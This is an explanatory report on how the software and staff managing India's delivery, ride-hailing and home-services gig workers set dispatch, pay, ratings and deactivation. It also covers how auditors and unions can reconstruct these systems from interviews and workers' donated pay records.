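# Aligning algorithmic managers with workers as well as platforms in India's gig economy

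## Who manages gig workers in India, and what aligning the manager means

Gig workers in India deliver meals and groceries, drive passengers and repair household wiring for customers who book them through smartphone apps. The company that runs the app is the platform, which Indian statutes also call an aggregator. Its software assigns jobs, sets pay, tracks workers' performance and can lock them out. That software, together with the rules and staff behind it, is the algorithmic manager. The platform chose the manager's aims, and where those aims don't account for workers' interests, workers bear much of the harm through unpaid waiting and unexplained penalties.

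The definition of the manager should include the platform's staff as well as its software. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, a study from IIT Madras, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) asked 16 workers in Bengaluru and around Delhi who decides on orders, pay and incentives. The workers named supervisors, store managers and even "a team in Bangalore". Kumar and Narayanan treat this largely as a misperception, since software makes the individual decisions. But the workers had a point, because although software may pick the rider for an order, people at the company decide how it ranks riders and when the rate card changes.

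### Four parties to one delivery

*Gigs with Guarantees* (Nair, Yadav and colleagues, 2022) describes four parties to a food delivery: the customer, the restaurant, the worker and the platform. The customer wants a hot meal soon and a small delivery fee. The restaurant wants its food collected when it is ready and a commission that leaves it a margin. The worker needs the trip to pay for the time and fuel it takes, including the ride to the restaurant and the ride back from the customer's home. The platform wants the customer to order again and the delivery to cost as little as possible.

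In quick commerce, which delivers groceries within minutes from small neighbourhood warehouses called dark stores, the dark store takes the restaurant's place. In ride-hailing and home services, the worker is also the seller.

Low pay is hard to fix within this arrangement because each remedy leaves someone worse off. In *FairFoody*, Gupta, Yadav and colleagues (2022) point out that having fewer riders gives each one more orders but makes customers wait longer, and that higher commissions or higher pay per delivery may hurt small restaurants most. Nair and colleagues add that a remedy has to cost the platform little enough that the platform will adopt it.

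### One order through the app

Dispatch is the step in which a platform's software decides which worker to offer each order. The software may wait before looking for a worker. In the simulations by Gupta and colleagues, it collects orders for three minutes and then matches the whole batch to the available riders. At Swiggy, one of India's large food delivery platforms, the software scores every order against the available riders within a set area and has one minute to finish dispatch for a whole city, according to a post published by the software company Lightbend.

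Gupta and colleagues write the expected delivery time of an order, leaving aside the moment the computation takes, as

$$\text{delivery time} = \max(\text{travel to restaurant},\ \text{cooking time}) + \text{travel to customer}$$

Delivery time counts only the longer of the rider's trip to the restaurant and the cooking time, because the rider travels while the kitchen cooks. In the worked example, reading the time units as minutes, the meal takes 5 minutes to cook and the customer lives 13 minutes from the restaurant. A rider 8 minutes away delivers in 8 + 13 = 21 minutes. A rider 3 minutes away waits 2 minutes for the food and delivers in 5 + 13 = 18 minutes. The standard objective is to minimise average delivery time over all orders, so for this order alone the software picks the nearer rider.

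A second rider, 5 minutes away, would also deliver in 18 minutes. The formula gives both riders the same score and the customer would notice no difference, but the choice determines who earns money from the order and who keeps waiting.

Mint reports that quick-commerce apps also combine nearby orders into a single run, weighing proximity, order value, delivery time and rider availability.

The rider can usually refuse an offer, but refusing lowers their acceptance rate, which Kumar and Narayanan list among the things platforms score, along with consistent log-ins, customer ratings, complaints and travel efficiency. During the trip, the app tracks the phone's location and sometimes prompts the rider for a selfie to check that the registered worker is the one on the bike. Afterwards, the customer may rate the worker or complain. Some systems automatically block a worker's account after a set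 number of infractions. Blocking an account, temporarily or permanently, is known as deactivation, and workers often call it ID blocking.

A worker's pay usually has two parts. Workers earn base pay for each order. Incentives are bonuses for reaching targets or working at set times, such as dinner or a festival.

Hourly pay depends on which hours are counted. Logged-in time is the time a worker is available on the app, including the gaps between orders. Working time is the part spent travelling for an order or waiting at the pick-up point. In the example by Gupta and colleagues, one rider is available for 25 minutes, rides for 13 and waits at a restaurant for 2. At 1 unit of pay per minute of riding and 0.8 per minute of waiting, the rider earns 14.6 units. That is 0.97 per minute of working time and 0.58 per minute of logged-in time, so a worker can honestly quote an hourly figure 40% lower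 than the platform's equally honest one. The platform pays nothing for the ten idle minutes under this formula, and a reserve of idle riders helps keep deliveries quick.

### How many workers

*India's Booming Gig and Platform Economy* (2022), by the government think tank NITI Aayog, put the gig workforce at 7.7 million in 2020–21 and projected 23.5 million by 2029–30. These widely cited figures were inferred, without a direct count, from characteristics such as living in a city, being 18 to 45 years old, having a mobile phone and a bank account, and belonging to a household below the 75th percentile of consumption. They also include gig workers who use no platform, such as casual wage workers. NITI Aayog recommended a separate enumeration.

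The government's Economic Survey of January 2026 gives a newer figure of 12 million gig workers in 2024–25, more than 2% of the workforce. The Survey took this figure from the Indian Staffing Federation, an industry body, according to Angel One's *Economic Survey Urges Policy Action on Gig Workers' Pay and Platform Regulation* (2026). It reports growth of 55% from 7.7 million. The 7.7 million matches NITI Aayog's estimate, so part of the growth may come from comparing two methods of counting.

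The consultancy Redseer found over 6 million monthly active workers in delivery, ride-hailing and home services, and expects 17 to 21 million by 2030 (Prokerala, *India's gig internet workforce likely to reach 17-21 million by 2030*, 2026). The 6 million figure is the best available for these sectors, and a better starting point than the larger totals for judging the reach of a platform rule or a pay floor, since many of the people in those totals never open a worker app.

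The government's register includes far fewer platform workers than any of these counts. About 1.15 million had enrolled on e-Shram, the national database of informal workers, by August 2026, according to IANS's *e-Shram portal marks five years with 31.89 crore registrations* (2026; a crore is ten million). That is under a fifth of Redseer's count.

### Outside employment law

India's Code on Social Security of 2020 defines a gig worker as someone who earns "outside of traditional employer-employee relationship", as the Press Information Bureau's government factsheet *Labour Reforms* (2025) words it. According to the factsheet, gig and platform workers were not recognised under the Minimum Wages Act of 1948 or the Payment of Wages Act of 1936.

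Employers owe employees a minimum wage for time at work. If a rider has no employer, nobody owes it, so a rider who waits two hours for one order is entitled only to the fee for that order. In January 2026 the Economic Survey proposed minimum earnings per hour or per task, with waiting time included (Dhar, 2026, *Economic Survey 2025-26 suggests minimum wage for gig workers*). The proposal was advice to the government and had no legal force.

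Indian industrial law entitles an employee with a year's continuous service to written notice, reasons and compensation when the employer lets them go. But when a platform blocks a worker's account, it has formally ended a commercial arrangement with an independent partner.

The 2020 Code, in force since late 2025, adds social insurance for gig workers but does not change their employment status. It defines an aggregator as a digital intermediary that connects buyers with sellers, and does not mention dispatch, ratings or penalties in that definition. The International Labour Organization's definition, which Kumar and Narayanan reproduce, is more accurate. Under it, a digital labour platform organises or facilitates work "using automated decision-making systems", whatever employment status its workers have.

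### What an aligned manager would be

Gig workers have no employment contract, so much of their protection has to be built into the algorithmic manager itself. Aligning that manager with workers as well as the platform therefore means answering three questions about it.

1. What does the system maximise?
2. Which limits must it respect, whatever that costs?
3. Who can correct it when it goes wrong?

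The delivery-time formula is a fair example of the objective an algorithmic manager is given. It includes terms for the kitchen, the road and the customer, but none for the worker's income. Software that minimises delivery time can therefore leave some riders idle all evening even when it works correctly. Taking workers into account means adding a term for their earnings and deciding how much delivery time or money the platform will give up to raise them.

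If workers' income is a term in the objective with a small weight, the software will sacrifice it whenever doing so saves enough delivery time. A limit, such as a pay floor that guarantees a minimum income for each logged-in hour, holds even when earnings are low, and the platform has to make up the difference. Dispatch systems already run under limits. Those in the model by Gupta and colleagues include the number of orders a vehicle can carry, the promised delivery time (45 minutes in their tests) and a cap on how far away a rider may be compared with the nearest one. These limits protect customers and keep routes practical. Kumar and Narayanan found one limit that protects workers directly, an automatic log-off that some platforms apply after a set number of hours to prevent driver fatigue.

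Correction covers single decisions and the rules behind them. Single decisions should be contestable, meaning that a worker can in practice learn why a decision was made, challenge it before a person and have it reversed. An app with a complaints chatbot that never reaches a person fails this test. Workers also need some way to object to rules before or after the platform changes them, and they improvise when they have none. When a company cut the pay of its quick-commerce riders in Delhi, Kumar and Narayanan watched them switch off their IDs and stop taking orders until it raised payouts again.

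A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. For example, a platform could add workers' income to the algorithm's objective one month and halve its weight the next. Unless somebody outside the company can see the change and contest it, riders would notice only that they were getting fewer orders in the evening.

### "Workers" are several interests

The Delhi strike also shows that workers can want different things. The riders complained that new hires were earning more for the same work. Platforms lose workers quickly and always need new ones, so paying recruits extra makes commercial sense, and the recruits had no reason to object. Some riders whose own pay had not changed joined the strike out of solidarity, but a designer cannot count on that.

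Workers also differ in their hours. A survey by the organisation Janpahal, cited by Kumar and Narayanan, found that 85% worked more than eight hours a day, while Redseer describes gig work as stop-gap and supplementary income. Both can be true, since a person can regard the job as temporary and still ride ten hours a day. Business Standard's *Gig workers' social security* (2026) notes that some workers use several apps, work occasionally, or hold a formal job alongside. Rules affect these workers differently from full-timers. A bonus for forty orders in a week rewards full-timers, and the new social security rules require 90 days a year with one platform, or 120 across several. Even a dispatch method designed for fairness can favour one group. The method by Gupta and colleagues evens out income over a long period, which serves people who spend a lot of time on the app better than someone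 who logs in for two hours on a Sunday.

Earnings also vary between riders. Gupta and colleagues ran six days of real orders from three Indian cities through a published dispatch method that minimises delivery time, and compared the best-paid quarter of riders with the worst-paid quarter. Location explained the difference in earnings, while hours worked and working at mealtimes did not. In one city the top earners worked mostly in the west, where there were more orders, and the bottom earners worked mostly in the east. Sending some western orders to eastern riders would narrow the gap, but western riders would earn less.

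The usual measure of such gaps is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where all earn the same, to about 1, where one person earns everything. The calculation adds up the differences in income between every pair of workers, counting each pair in both directions, and divides by twice the number of workers times their total income:

$$\text{Gini} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n\sum_j x_j}$$

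If three riders earn ₹60, ₹90 and ₹150 per logged-in hour, the Gini coefficient of their earnings is 0.2. The differences between their earnings are 30, 60 and 90, which add up to 180, or 360 counting each pair twice. Dividing 360 by twice the number of riders times their total income (2 × 3 × 300 = 1,800) gives 0.2. The coefficient would be 0 if each rider earned ₹100 and 0.67 if one earned all ₹300. That is the maximum for three people, and the maximum approaches 1 as the group grows. In the three cities that Gupta and colleagues simulated, dispatch for speed alone gave values between 0.51 and 0.56.

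A Gini coefficient in a platform's report depends on which hours the platform counts. Suppose the three riders all earn ₹200 per hour of working time, but the app keeps them busy for 30%, 45% and 75% of the time they are logged in. Their Gini coefficient is 0 per hour of working time, but still 0.2 per hour of logged-in time. The coefficient also doesn't measure the level of pay. If all three riders' earnings were halved, it would stay at 0.2, so a platform can report a low and stable figure while every rider earns less than the minimum wage.

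## Finding out what dispatch, pay, ratings and deactivation are set to achieve

An auditor who could read a platform's code would look up the objective there. Regulators and workers usually see only the app and its effects, and have to reason backwards from those. The job becomes manageable when they take the algorithmic manager apart. Six components cover most of what happens to a rider in a week: slot booking, order offers, pay (base pay and incentives together), ratings and acceptance rates, location and selfie checks, and deactivation. For each one, the auditor writes down four things:

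1. the platform's aim, such as having enough riders logged in at dinner time
2. the signal the app measures, such as the share of offers a rider accepts
3. the action that follows, such as a later turn at booking slots
4. who bears the error, meaning who loses time or money when the signal is wrong.

The action is the easiest to fill in because workers see it happen, such as when offers stop coming or the app locks. The signal is harder to find, though help pages and support tickets name some signals and the worker's own app may show others. One worker whom Kumar and Narayanan interviewed had never opened the tabs in his app that report acceptance rates and on-time completions, so an auditor can usefully begin by spending an hour with a worker opening every tab.

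To see who bears the cost of an error, the auditor considers a case where the signal is wrong and asks who gains or loses money. *There's no ghost in the machine!* (Sanjay, Chami and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case at Urban Company, a home-services platform. A worker's phone had a network problem, so he never received a job notification, and the system recorded the job as missed. The company told him it couldn't help because he had not accepted the job, so he bore the whole cost of the network fault.

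Nobody can see an aim directly. Companies state their aims, but a component may serve several at once, and the way to tell which one dominates is to find cases where they conflict. Suppose rider A is 3 minutes from the pick-up point and has a customer rating of 4.5, while rider B is 5 minutes away and has a rating of 4.9. Software that only minimises time offers the order to A. If B keeps winning such orders, the software must be trading minutes for ratings. Suppose it ranks riders by minutes minus *w* times the rating, lowest first. Then B wins only if

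$$5 - 4.9w < 3 - 4.5w, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad w > 5$$

so the software gives up more than five minutes of speed for one full rating point. Real dispatch scores have more terms than this, but the reasoning is the same: the choices the software makes between two riders reveal what it values and by how much.

For each entry, the auditor should also record whether someone saw it on a screen, the company stated it, or a worker inferred it from experience. Most of the evidence about Indian platforms comes from interviews, so readers need this note to judge how much weight to give each entry.

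### What the interviews establish

Kumar and Narayanan work at the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, and one of them used to work for an Indian gig platform. They interviewed 16 workers and 21 other people, including the chief executive of BigBasket, the head of data science at Zepto, union organisers, researchers and an official of the International Labour Organization. They met most of the workers in person, some at dark stores, and spoke to the others by video. Interviews with 16 workers can show that a practice exists but not how common it is.

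Most of the workers attributed the software's decisions to people, so their accounts of what the app did can be accurate even when their explanations of why are guesses. One worker doubted that an explanation from the company would help, because workers would not follow "the maths".

Some of the study's evidence is more direct than the rest. The researchers saw the Delhi strike over pay. Drivers told them that a platform records a late start after a delay of only five minutes and makes no allowance for traffic on the way to the customer. A few trip records would be enough to check this. Two other claims came from interviews with people other than workers. One interviewee said workers often complain that new riders get more orders and better pay than experienced ones. The other is the best-known allegation, that orders slow down just as a rider nears an incentive target. Kumar and Narayanan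 report that workers perceive the slowdown as deliberate, which is weaker evidence than a measured slowdown.

Sanjay and colleagues, from the NGO IT for Change and the National Law School in Bengaluru, interviewed 26 workers and five union organisers between November 2024 and February 2025. Thirteen of the workers had jobs in an Amazon warehouse, so the evidence on delivery, driving and home services comes from the other thirteen. The researchers recruited partly through unions and referrals, so workers with grievances are probably overrepresented.

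A food-delivery worker told Sanjay and colleagues that he had seen a large LED display in Swiggy's Bengaluru office that maps where riders are. He said officials use it to break up gatherings by sending the riders orders in opposite directions. He saw the display but inferred its purpose, and ordinary dispatch would also scatter a cluster of idle riders by sending them orders. The researchers find his suspicion plausible because the company has blocked the IDs of protesting workers. An auditor could test it by checking whether gatherings break up faster than the flow of orders in that area would explain.

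Kumar and Narayanan also list harmful design patterns, such as countdown timers on offers, pay that the app reveals only after the job, and incentive thresholds that change without notice. They take these from earlier research, so the list is more useful as a guide to what to look for than as evidence about any particular Indian app.

### The platforms' case

Platforms have ordinary reasons for most of these components, and the aims column should include them. Executives and other industry interviewees told Kumar and Narayanan that the software is meant to put the right number of workers in each place, based on past demand and live conditions. Without incentives, a platform would have too few riders at eight in the evening and too many at four in the afternoon.

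Selfie checks and location tracking target fraud, mainly workers lending their accounts to others. One worker said that a friend sometimes works on his ID. A customer who lets an electrician into the house has good reason to want the person the platform verified.

Apps have also made it much quicker to start work. Workers upload their documents and pay a small fee online, and onboarding that used to take days now takes hours. One electrician told Kumar and Narayanan that he had been unemployed and had handed out visiting cards without success, but that since joining a platform he has been able to support his family and pay off his debt. Eternal, which owns the food-delivery app Zomato and the quick-commerce app Blinkit, took on 310,000 delivery workers in the financial year 2025–26, according to Business Today's *Zomato, Blinkit onboard 3.1 lakh delivery partners in FY26, says Deepinder Goyal*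 (2026). Turnover in this work is high, and the figure does not show how many stayed.

Quick hiring helps to explain why platforms monitor workers so closely afterwards. Software can check in minutes whether an applicant has a licence and a bank account, but industry interviewees said it is much worse at judging reliability. Platforms that hire within hours therefore screen workers after they start, through ratings, acceptance rates and deactivation.

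One interviewee argued that competition keeps pay fair, because a rider who feels underpaid can open a rival app. This works only if riders can compare pay, which is difficult when rate cards change without notice and pay depends on vehicle type, performance and surge pricing.

### Booked slots and the choice of hours

Slot booking limits the flexible hours that platforms advertise. Riders reserve blocks of time in advance, and their performance tier determines how early they can book. A food-delivery worker in Belagavi told Sanjay and colleagues that gold-tier workers book well ahead, while silver and bronze workers can book only a day before. Peak-hour slots then disappear in under 15 minutes, so a rider who is on a delivery when booking opens may find only off-peak hours left.

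At Swiggy, according to the same study, a rider's tier depends on customer ratings, cancellations and compliance with platform rules. Workers in Bengaluru said that gold is hard to keep because it takes both high ratings and few cancellations. The platform aims to have a predictable number of riders in each block, and it uses a score of past behaviour to decide how early each rider can book. If the score is wrong, the rider loses a dinner shift and the platform fills the slot with someone else.

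In 2023 the home-services platform Urban Company introduced auto-acceptance, which assigns bookings to workers who opt in without letting them accept or refuse each one. Workers told Sanjay and colleagues that they can't easily leave it during the day. The company excuses cancellations only for an accident or for an illness with a doctor's note, and the note covers a single day. A union organiser said that workers who opt in may earn more, but that women with care duties find it hard to opt in and so earn less.

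In *Why gig workers can’t choose working hours even in extreme weather*, Krishnamurthy (2026) interviewed a 43-year-old Urban Company worker in Faridabad, near Delhi, referred to as Ganga. Ganga joined about ten years ago for the flexible hours. By October 2026 the app was assigning her bookings automatically, and she could cancel four in 28 days before the company sent her for retraining or paused her access.

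Ganga described a guarantee of ₹45,000 a month for workers who are available for 80 hours on weekdays between 11 am and 6 pm, and at weekends. She is available for 6 to 12 hours a day and typically earns ₹30,000 to ₹40,000. If the 80 hours are a monthly figure, she is available for far more than that, so she is probably not available at the right times or doesn't meet some further condition. The guarantee pays for particular hours, including the hottest part of the day on weekdays.

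In May 2026 Ganga was on her way to a booking when heavy rain flooded the roads. She raised a ticket asking to cancel. The help centre replied that it had received no weather update and that she must arrive on time or cancel the booking herself, which would presumably have used up one of her four cancellations. The customer cancelled instead. The system was set to keep appointments, but its signals did not include the flood, so Ganga had to choose between a dangerous trip and a mark on her record. Urban Company had not answered Krishnamurthy's questions when the article appeared. An interviewee told Kumar and Narayanan about the same gap at an e-commerce warehouse, where the system reportedly kept enforcing targets while the building was flooded.

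Janpahal and the Gig Workers Association surveyed 1,000 platform workers in ten cities and released the results in September 2026. *Platform workers face high occupational risks, limited protection* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that 778 had worked in extreme weather. Of these, 96.57% said heat affected their ability to work, or about three-quarters of everyone surveyed. Among all respondents, 62.2% had no health insurance, 44.2% had no accident insurance, and 59.3% had received no safety training or resources from their platforms. Both organisations campaign for workers, and the survey doesn't show how much of the heat exposure is caused by slot rules or cancellation limits. Delivery riders would feel the heat under any booking system, but the rules affect whether they can stop at two in the afternoon without losing something.

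Of the workers surveyed, more than 57% worked over 49 hours a week, including 23.4% who worked over 70, according to *インドのギグワーカー、高いリスクと乏しい保護* (Deshmukh, 2026), a Japanese summary of the newspaper's report. Of those who had experienced a safety incident, 62.2% had nearly collided with a vehicle and 27% had been in a traffic accident.

Some platforms automatically log drivers off to limit fatigue. This protects drivers, but each platform counts only the hours worked on its own app. A driver who is logged off can open another app, and unless the companies share records, neither will know that the driver has been on the road for fourteen hours. To judge a log-off rule, an auditor needs the hours limit, the length of the forced break, and a rough estimate of how many workers continue on other apps.

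### Order offers and the slowdown near a target

Offers are easy for workers to study in quick commerce. Riders waiting outside the same dark store are all equally near to it, so distance can't explain why one of them gets the next order. If ten riders wrote down their arrival times, their tiers and who got each offer for a week, their notes would show whether the app gives out orders by arrival time or favours some riders. They could also use the notes to test two claims about dispatch. Some workers told Kumar and Narayanan that the app favours people who work long hours, and others complain that it favours new recruits. The riders would also need to record when the app combines several orders into one run, since a rider with three orders may have been given only one trip.

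Cases where a worker's wishes conflict with delivery speed also reveal what dispatch is set to achieve. Apps may offer riders an option to receive orders along their way home. A worker who rides for both Swiggy and Zomato told Sanjay and colleagues that the option is never honoured. He described a rider who chose it but received orders far from his house, and who worked an extra hour because refusing them would have hurt his incentive pay. There may have been no orders in the rider's direction that evening, which the platform's records would show. If there were some and the app passed him over, it gives his journey home little or no weight when assigning orders.

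The auditor should also treat the offer screen as evidence, noting whether it shows the full pay and the distance before the rider accepts, and how many seconds the rider has to decide. If the distance shown is shorter than the actual route, the rider buys the extra fuel and is not paid for the extra time.

The claimed slowdown in orders near incentive targets could have several causes, so it needs careful interpretation. Zomato riders in Bengaluru told Sanjay and colleagues that the bonus requires them to be logged in from 12 to 3 pm and from 7 to 10 pm. They said that as they near the target, orders go to riders several kilometres away even when they themselves are close to the pick-up point.

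A platform has a financial reason to withhold orders from riders who are close to a bonus. Kumar and Narayanan drew up a model bonus notice that pays ₹600 for 40 trips and ₹1,400 for 60. Under those terms, a rider's sixtieth trip costs the platform the usual fee plus ₹800. If the dispatch score includes everything the platform will pay for an order, a rider on 59 trips looks ₹800 more expensive than a nearby rider who is not about to earn a bonus, so the other rider gets the order. This can happen even if no engineer wrote a rule against paying bonuses. If the score includes only time, the bonus has no effect on who gets the order. An auditor should therefore ask the company whether incentive payments enter the cost that dispatch minimises, which is more useful than asking whether it withholds orders on purpose.

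Orders could seem to slow near a bonus target for other reasons. Riders tend to approach their targets late in the evening, when orders are falling anyway. The bonus also draws more riders online, so each gets fewer orders. A dispatch system designed to even out incomes would pass over the riders who had already earned the most that day. A twelve-minute wait is also more memorable when a rider is one order short of an ₹800 bonus.

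Comparing riders at the same time and place can help show why a rider's orders slow down near a bonus target. Suppose a rider waits 8 minutes for an order at 8 pm, then 14 minutes at 9:45 pm, when one order short of the target. If riders in the same area who are ten orders short also wait 14 minutes at 9:45 pm, falling demand or a crowd of riders explains the slowdown. If they wait 8 minutes, the first rider's wait is probably longer because of being close to the target. If that difference disappears on a day without a bonus, that would rule out a dispatch rule that evens out riders' income. This comparison requires time-stamped records from many riders, which also show how much pay varies from week to week, something interviews can't measure.

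### How ratings and refusals return as less work

Customers' stars and complaints go into a score that sets the rider's tier. The tier determines which slots are left for the rider, and the slots determine how many orders the rider can expect. Kumar and Narayanan's interviewees say that performance also affects how work is allocated. A bad rating can therefore reduce a rider's income the following week without any penalty appearing in the app.

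Workers disagree about how much a good rating helps. An Urban Company worker told Sanjay and colleagues that his rating had never fallen below 4.8 and was usually 5, but that this had not increased his earnings. He was sure, however, that bad ratings lead to punishment, up to a blocked ID. His experience is consistent with software that uses ratings as a cut-off, treating everyone above some threshold equally and penalising those below it. An auditor can distinguish a cut-off from a sliding scale by comparing job offers across workers with different ratings and looking for a sudden drop.

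The signal is also noisy. Another worker described a complaint tag, "Professional not reachable", that counts against the worker. Customers told him they choose it because the app offers no better description of what went wrong.

Refusals and cancellations have the same weakness. Namma Yatri is a ride-hailing app that charges drivers a flat subscription and takes no commission. One of its drivers told Sanjay and colleagues that he cancels when a customer has not appeared after ten minutes, and that the app gives him no way to record the reason. He said the app had flagged him for cancelling and that he now sees fewer rides. This is one driver's account, but it suggests that changing the business model does not remove the problem, because a company that takes no commission still wants drivers who turn up and can still mistake a customer's absence for a driver's unreliability.

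### Location, selfies and deactivation

The main question about location and selfie data is whether the platform uses them only to prevent fraud and confirm deliveries, as it states. Interviewees told Kumar and Narayanan that some platforms also track location when the worker's app is off, record calls made through the platform, and check which other gig apps are on the phone. A wish to keep workers from leaving would explain the checks for rival apps, but fraud control does not. An auditor can check part of this without the company's help, because the phone's permission settings show whether the app can read location in the background. Errors can harm the platform, when a check misses a borrowed account, or the worker, when a check wrongly fails, as when an app penalised one worker over a uniform he was wearing.

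Deactivation is the most severe action platforms take against workers, but they also take milder ones. Another Urban Company worker said that sofa cleaning, one of the better jobs, disappeared from his profile after he complained about his work area. The company blamed a customer complaint that he had never heard of. An interviewee told Kumar and Narayanan that platforms have blocked some workers after they raised concerns or joined protests. Establishing a link would require the dates of protests and blocks for many workers, and the dates of any blocks for comparable workers who did not protest. Whatever the reason for a block, the worker earns nothing on that app until somebody reverses it, while the platform loses little because other riders can take the orders.

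### What became of the ten-minute promise

In January 2026 labour minister Mansukh Mandaviya met Blinkit, Zepto, Zomato and Swiggy and persuaded them to drop the ten-minute delivery claim, according to ThePrint's *Blinkit drops 10-minute delivery claim after Labour Min intervenes*. On 13 January Blinkit replaced the tagline "10,000+ products delivered in 10 minutes" with "30,000+ products delivered at your doorstep" (Onmanorama, *No more '10-minute delivery'*, 2026). Zepto and Swiggy's Instamart also removed the claim, but the companies insisted that fast delivery would continue (Republic World, *After Blinkit, Zepto and Instamart Drop ‘10-Minute Delivery’ Promise*).

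Blinkit dropped its 10-minute delivery branding after the government intervened, but there is no sign that this changed dispatch or pay. Upadhyay, in *Blinkit removes 10 min delivery branding after govt intervention*, found that Blinkit's website and app still showed delivery times as low as 8 minutes in some places. Ten days after the change, the Karnataka App-based Workers Union said that delivery workers had yet to see any meaningful effect (Rediff, 2026). In April, DW's *India's quick-commerce boom comes with human cost* (2026) described riders in Delhi who still earned per order and worked long hours under intense pressure from incentives.

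Deepinder Goyal, the founder of Zomato, had argued shortly before that the 10-minute promise put no pressure on riders. He cited an average of 2.03 km per Blinkit order in 2025 and about 8 minutes of driving (The Week, 2026), or about 15 km/h. That gentle speed supports his view that short distances make quick delivery possible. But 8 minutes of driving leaves only 2 minutes for picking, packing and handing over the order, so an average trip has almost no slack. A customer told NDTV that deliveries often took 20 to 25 minutes at busy times. The average also obscures the riders who matter most for safety, those on long trips in the rain. A better measure would be the speed and lateness of the slowest tenth of trips, by hour and weather.

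Goyal also wrote on X that riders do not see the ten-minute timer. Hiding the timer removes one source of pressure, but a delay can still affect the rider's score. Kumar and Narayanan list complaints about delays among the performance signals, and a customer who was shown 8 minutes and waited 16 may complain. The platform should therefore say whether missing the time shown to the customer affects a rider's tier, offers or pay, because if it does, the promise still governs the rider's work even when no advert mentions it.

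### The map for one quick-commerce rider

The table below fills in the map for a composite rider who works evening slots from a dark store. The evidence comes from several platforms, including some in food delivery, so an auditor should check each entry against the rider's own app.

| Component | Platform's aim | Signal | Action | Who bears the error | How anyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
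| Slot booking | Enough riders at each peak | Tier, from ratings, cancellations and compliance | Higher tiers book earlier | Rider, who loses the dinner slot | Food-delivery workers' accounts in Sanjay and colleagues |
| Order offers | Fast, cheap delivery | Location, availability, past performance | Next order goes to one of the waiting riders | Rider, who waits unpaid | Platforms state the aim; how the app chooses between riders at one store is unknown |
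| Base pay and incentives | Riders online at peak, at low cost | Completed orders, log-in during set hours | Fee per order, bonus at the target | Rider, who misses the whole bonus by one order | Bonus terms are visible in the app; the slowdown near the target is workers' inference |
| Ratings and acceptance rate | Reliable service | Stars, complaints, lateness, refusals | Change of tier, fewer offers, warnings | Rider, including for traffic and slow packing | Kumar and Narayanan list the signals; their weights are unknown |
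| Location and selfie checks | Stopping account sharing, confirming delivery | GPS position, photograph | Penalty or locked app | Rider when a check wrongly fails, platform when it misses a borrowed ID | Platforms and workers agree on the purpose; tracking off duty is an allegation |
| Deactivation | Removing fraud and poor service | Number of infractions, serious complaints | Automatic block, temporary or permanent | Rider, who loses all income from the app | Interviewees describe the automatic block; the link to protests is unproven |

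## Auditing pay from workers' own records

Platforms hold the records needed to test claims such as the slowdown near a bonus, and each rider's app shows only a small part of them. In data donation, workers share their own app records so that outsiders can study the system. With enough of these records, an auditor can estimate a platform's pay per kilometre or per hour without the company's help.

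In *Forced Volatility*, Sekharan, Kasliwal and colleagues (2026) tried auditing pay from workers' own records in Delhi. Their group, the Internet Research Lab, worked with the Rajdhani App Workers Union to build GigSaathi, a WhatsApp chatbot to which Blinkit riders could send screenshots of their pay. Team member Omir Kumar also co-wrote the earlier IIT Madras interview study, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected teams. *Forced Volatility* simply cites the interview study for the point that apps give workers no exact breakdown of their pay.

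### From a screenshot to a pay estimate

An audit of this kind has five steps: recruiting workers, collecting their records, extracting the figures, modelling pay and returning the results.

**Recruiting.** A union or workers' group usually recruits participants, because riders have little reason to trust a stranger with their income records. *FairFare* (Calacci, Rao and colleagues, 2025) gathered records from 45 Uber drivers through a union in Colorado, which advertised by email, on WhatsApp and at the airport. The union also improved the method. The researchers had planned to put a QR code in each car so that passengers could report what they had paid, but dropped the idea after drivers pointed out that a passenger might complain and Uber might then block the driver's account. An auditor should ask workers early on which step could get their account blocked.

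Riders can send screenshots in a chat, which needs no new app but takes effort every time. The Colorado drivers linked their Uber accounts through Argyle, a service that retrieves payroll records, and this produced 76,625 trips going back to 2017. Linking was more convenient, but drivers had to trust another company with their accounts. Calacci and colleagues stored names and account numbers apart from the trips and deleted a driver's data on request, but they could not rule out that a court might force someone to reveal who had taken part.

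**Extracting.** Software has to read the figures from each image, and it makes mistakes. The closest precedent to GigSaathi is the Shipt Calculator, a text-message bot for workers at the American grocery-delivery company Shipt. Its text recognition sometimes dropped a digit and turned a $16 order into a $6 one. In *Bargaining with the Black-Box*, Calacci and Pentland (2022) therefore kept only orders whose tip and base pay added up to the recorded total. They also dropped orders that paid more than $55 and workers who had sent fewer than ten. These filters left 5,271 of 5,684 orders and 140 of 201 workers. A cap like the $55 one can remove real high payouts along with the errors, so an auditor should also check a random batch of screenshots by eye and publish the error rate.

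**Modelling.** An auditor needs a baseline to compare pay with. Shipt had published its old formula, $5 per order plus 7.5% of the value of the goods, so a $50 order paid $8.75. Calacci and Pentland compared what each order would have earned under that formula with what Shipt paid under its new, undisclosed one. Average pay per order rose, but 41% of the workers earned less than before, which an audit of averages would have missed. Delhi riders no longer have such a baseline. According to the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), which part-funded the GigSaathi pilot, one rider told the project's team that weekly rate cards stated a minimum rate per kilometre before the pandemic. The cards disappeared as the platforms grew.

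Auditors can return results to the workers who supply the records. Shipt workers who had sent in records of ten orders could text the word "PAY" to learn their average pay and what the old formula would have paid them. *Gig2Gether* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that gives gig workers charts of their own income, a work planner and help with tax. The results may contradict what workers believe. The Colorado drivers guessed that Uber kept 55% of the fare, but their records showed 33%. An auditor should agree with the union beforehand that the findings will be published whatever they are.

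### Why GigSaathi collected so little

The team planned to sign up 10 to 12 riders at each of five Blinkit dark stores and have them send a payout screenshot every week. Fifty riders would have supplied 1,300 weekly records in six months. The team collected 23 weekly records, plus records of 41 single orders.

The researchers tried to save the plan by having the chatbot send reminders, first every Monday and later every day. They also visited in person eight times, cut the number of stores to three and eventually took records from any rider they met.

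Turnover was the largest obstacle. On each visit the researchers found new riders at the same warehouse. Many were young men from Bihar, Uttar Pradesh or Haryana who moved between Delhi and their villages, and others rode part-time for extra income. According to People Matters, Goyal said Zomato's average delivery worker worked 38 days in 2025 and only 2.3% worked more than 250. Those figures are for food delivery, but if Blinkit's are similar, a study that needs the same riders every week for months will lose most of them.

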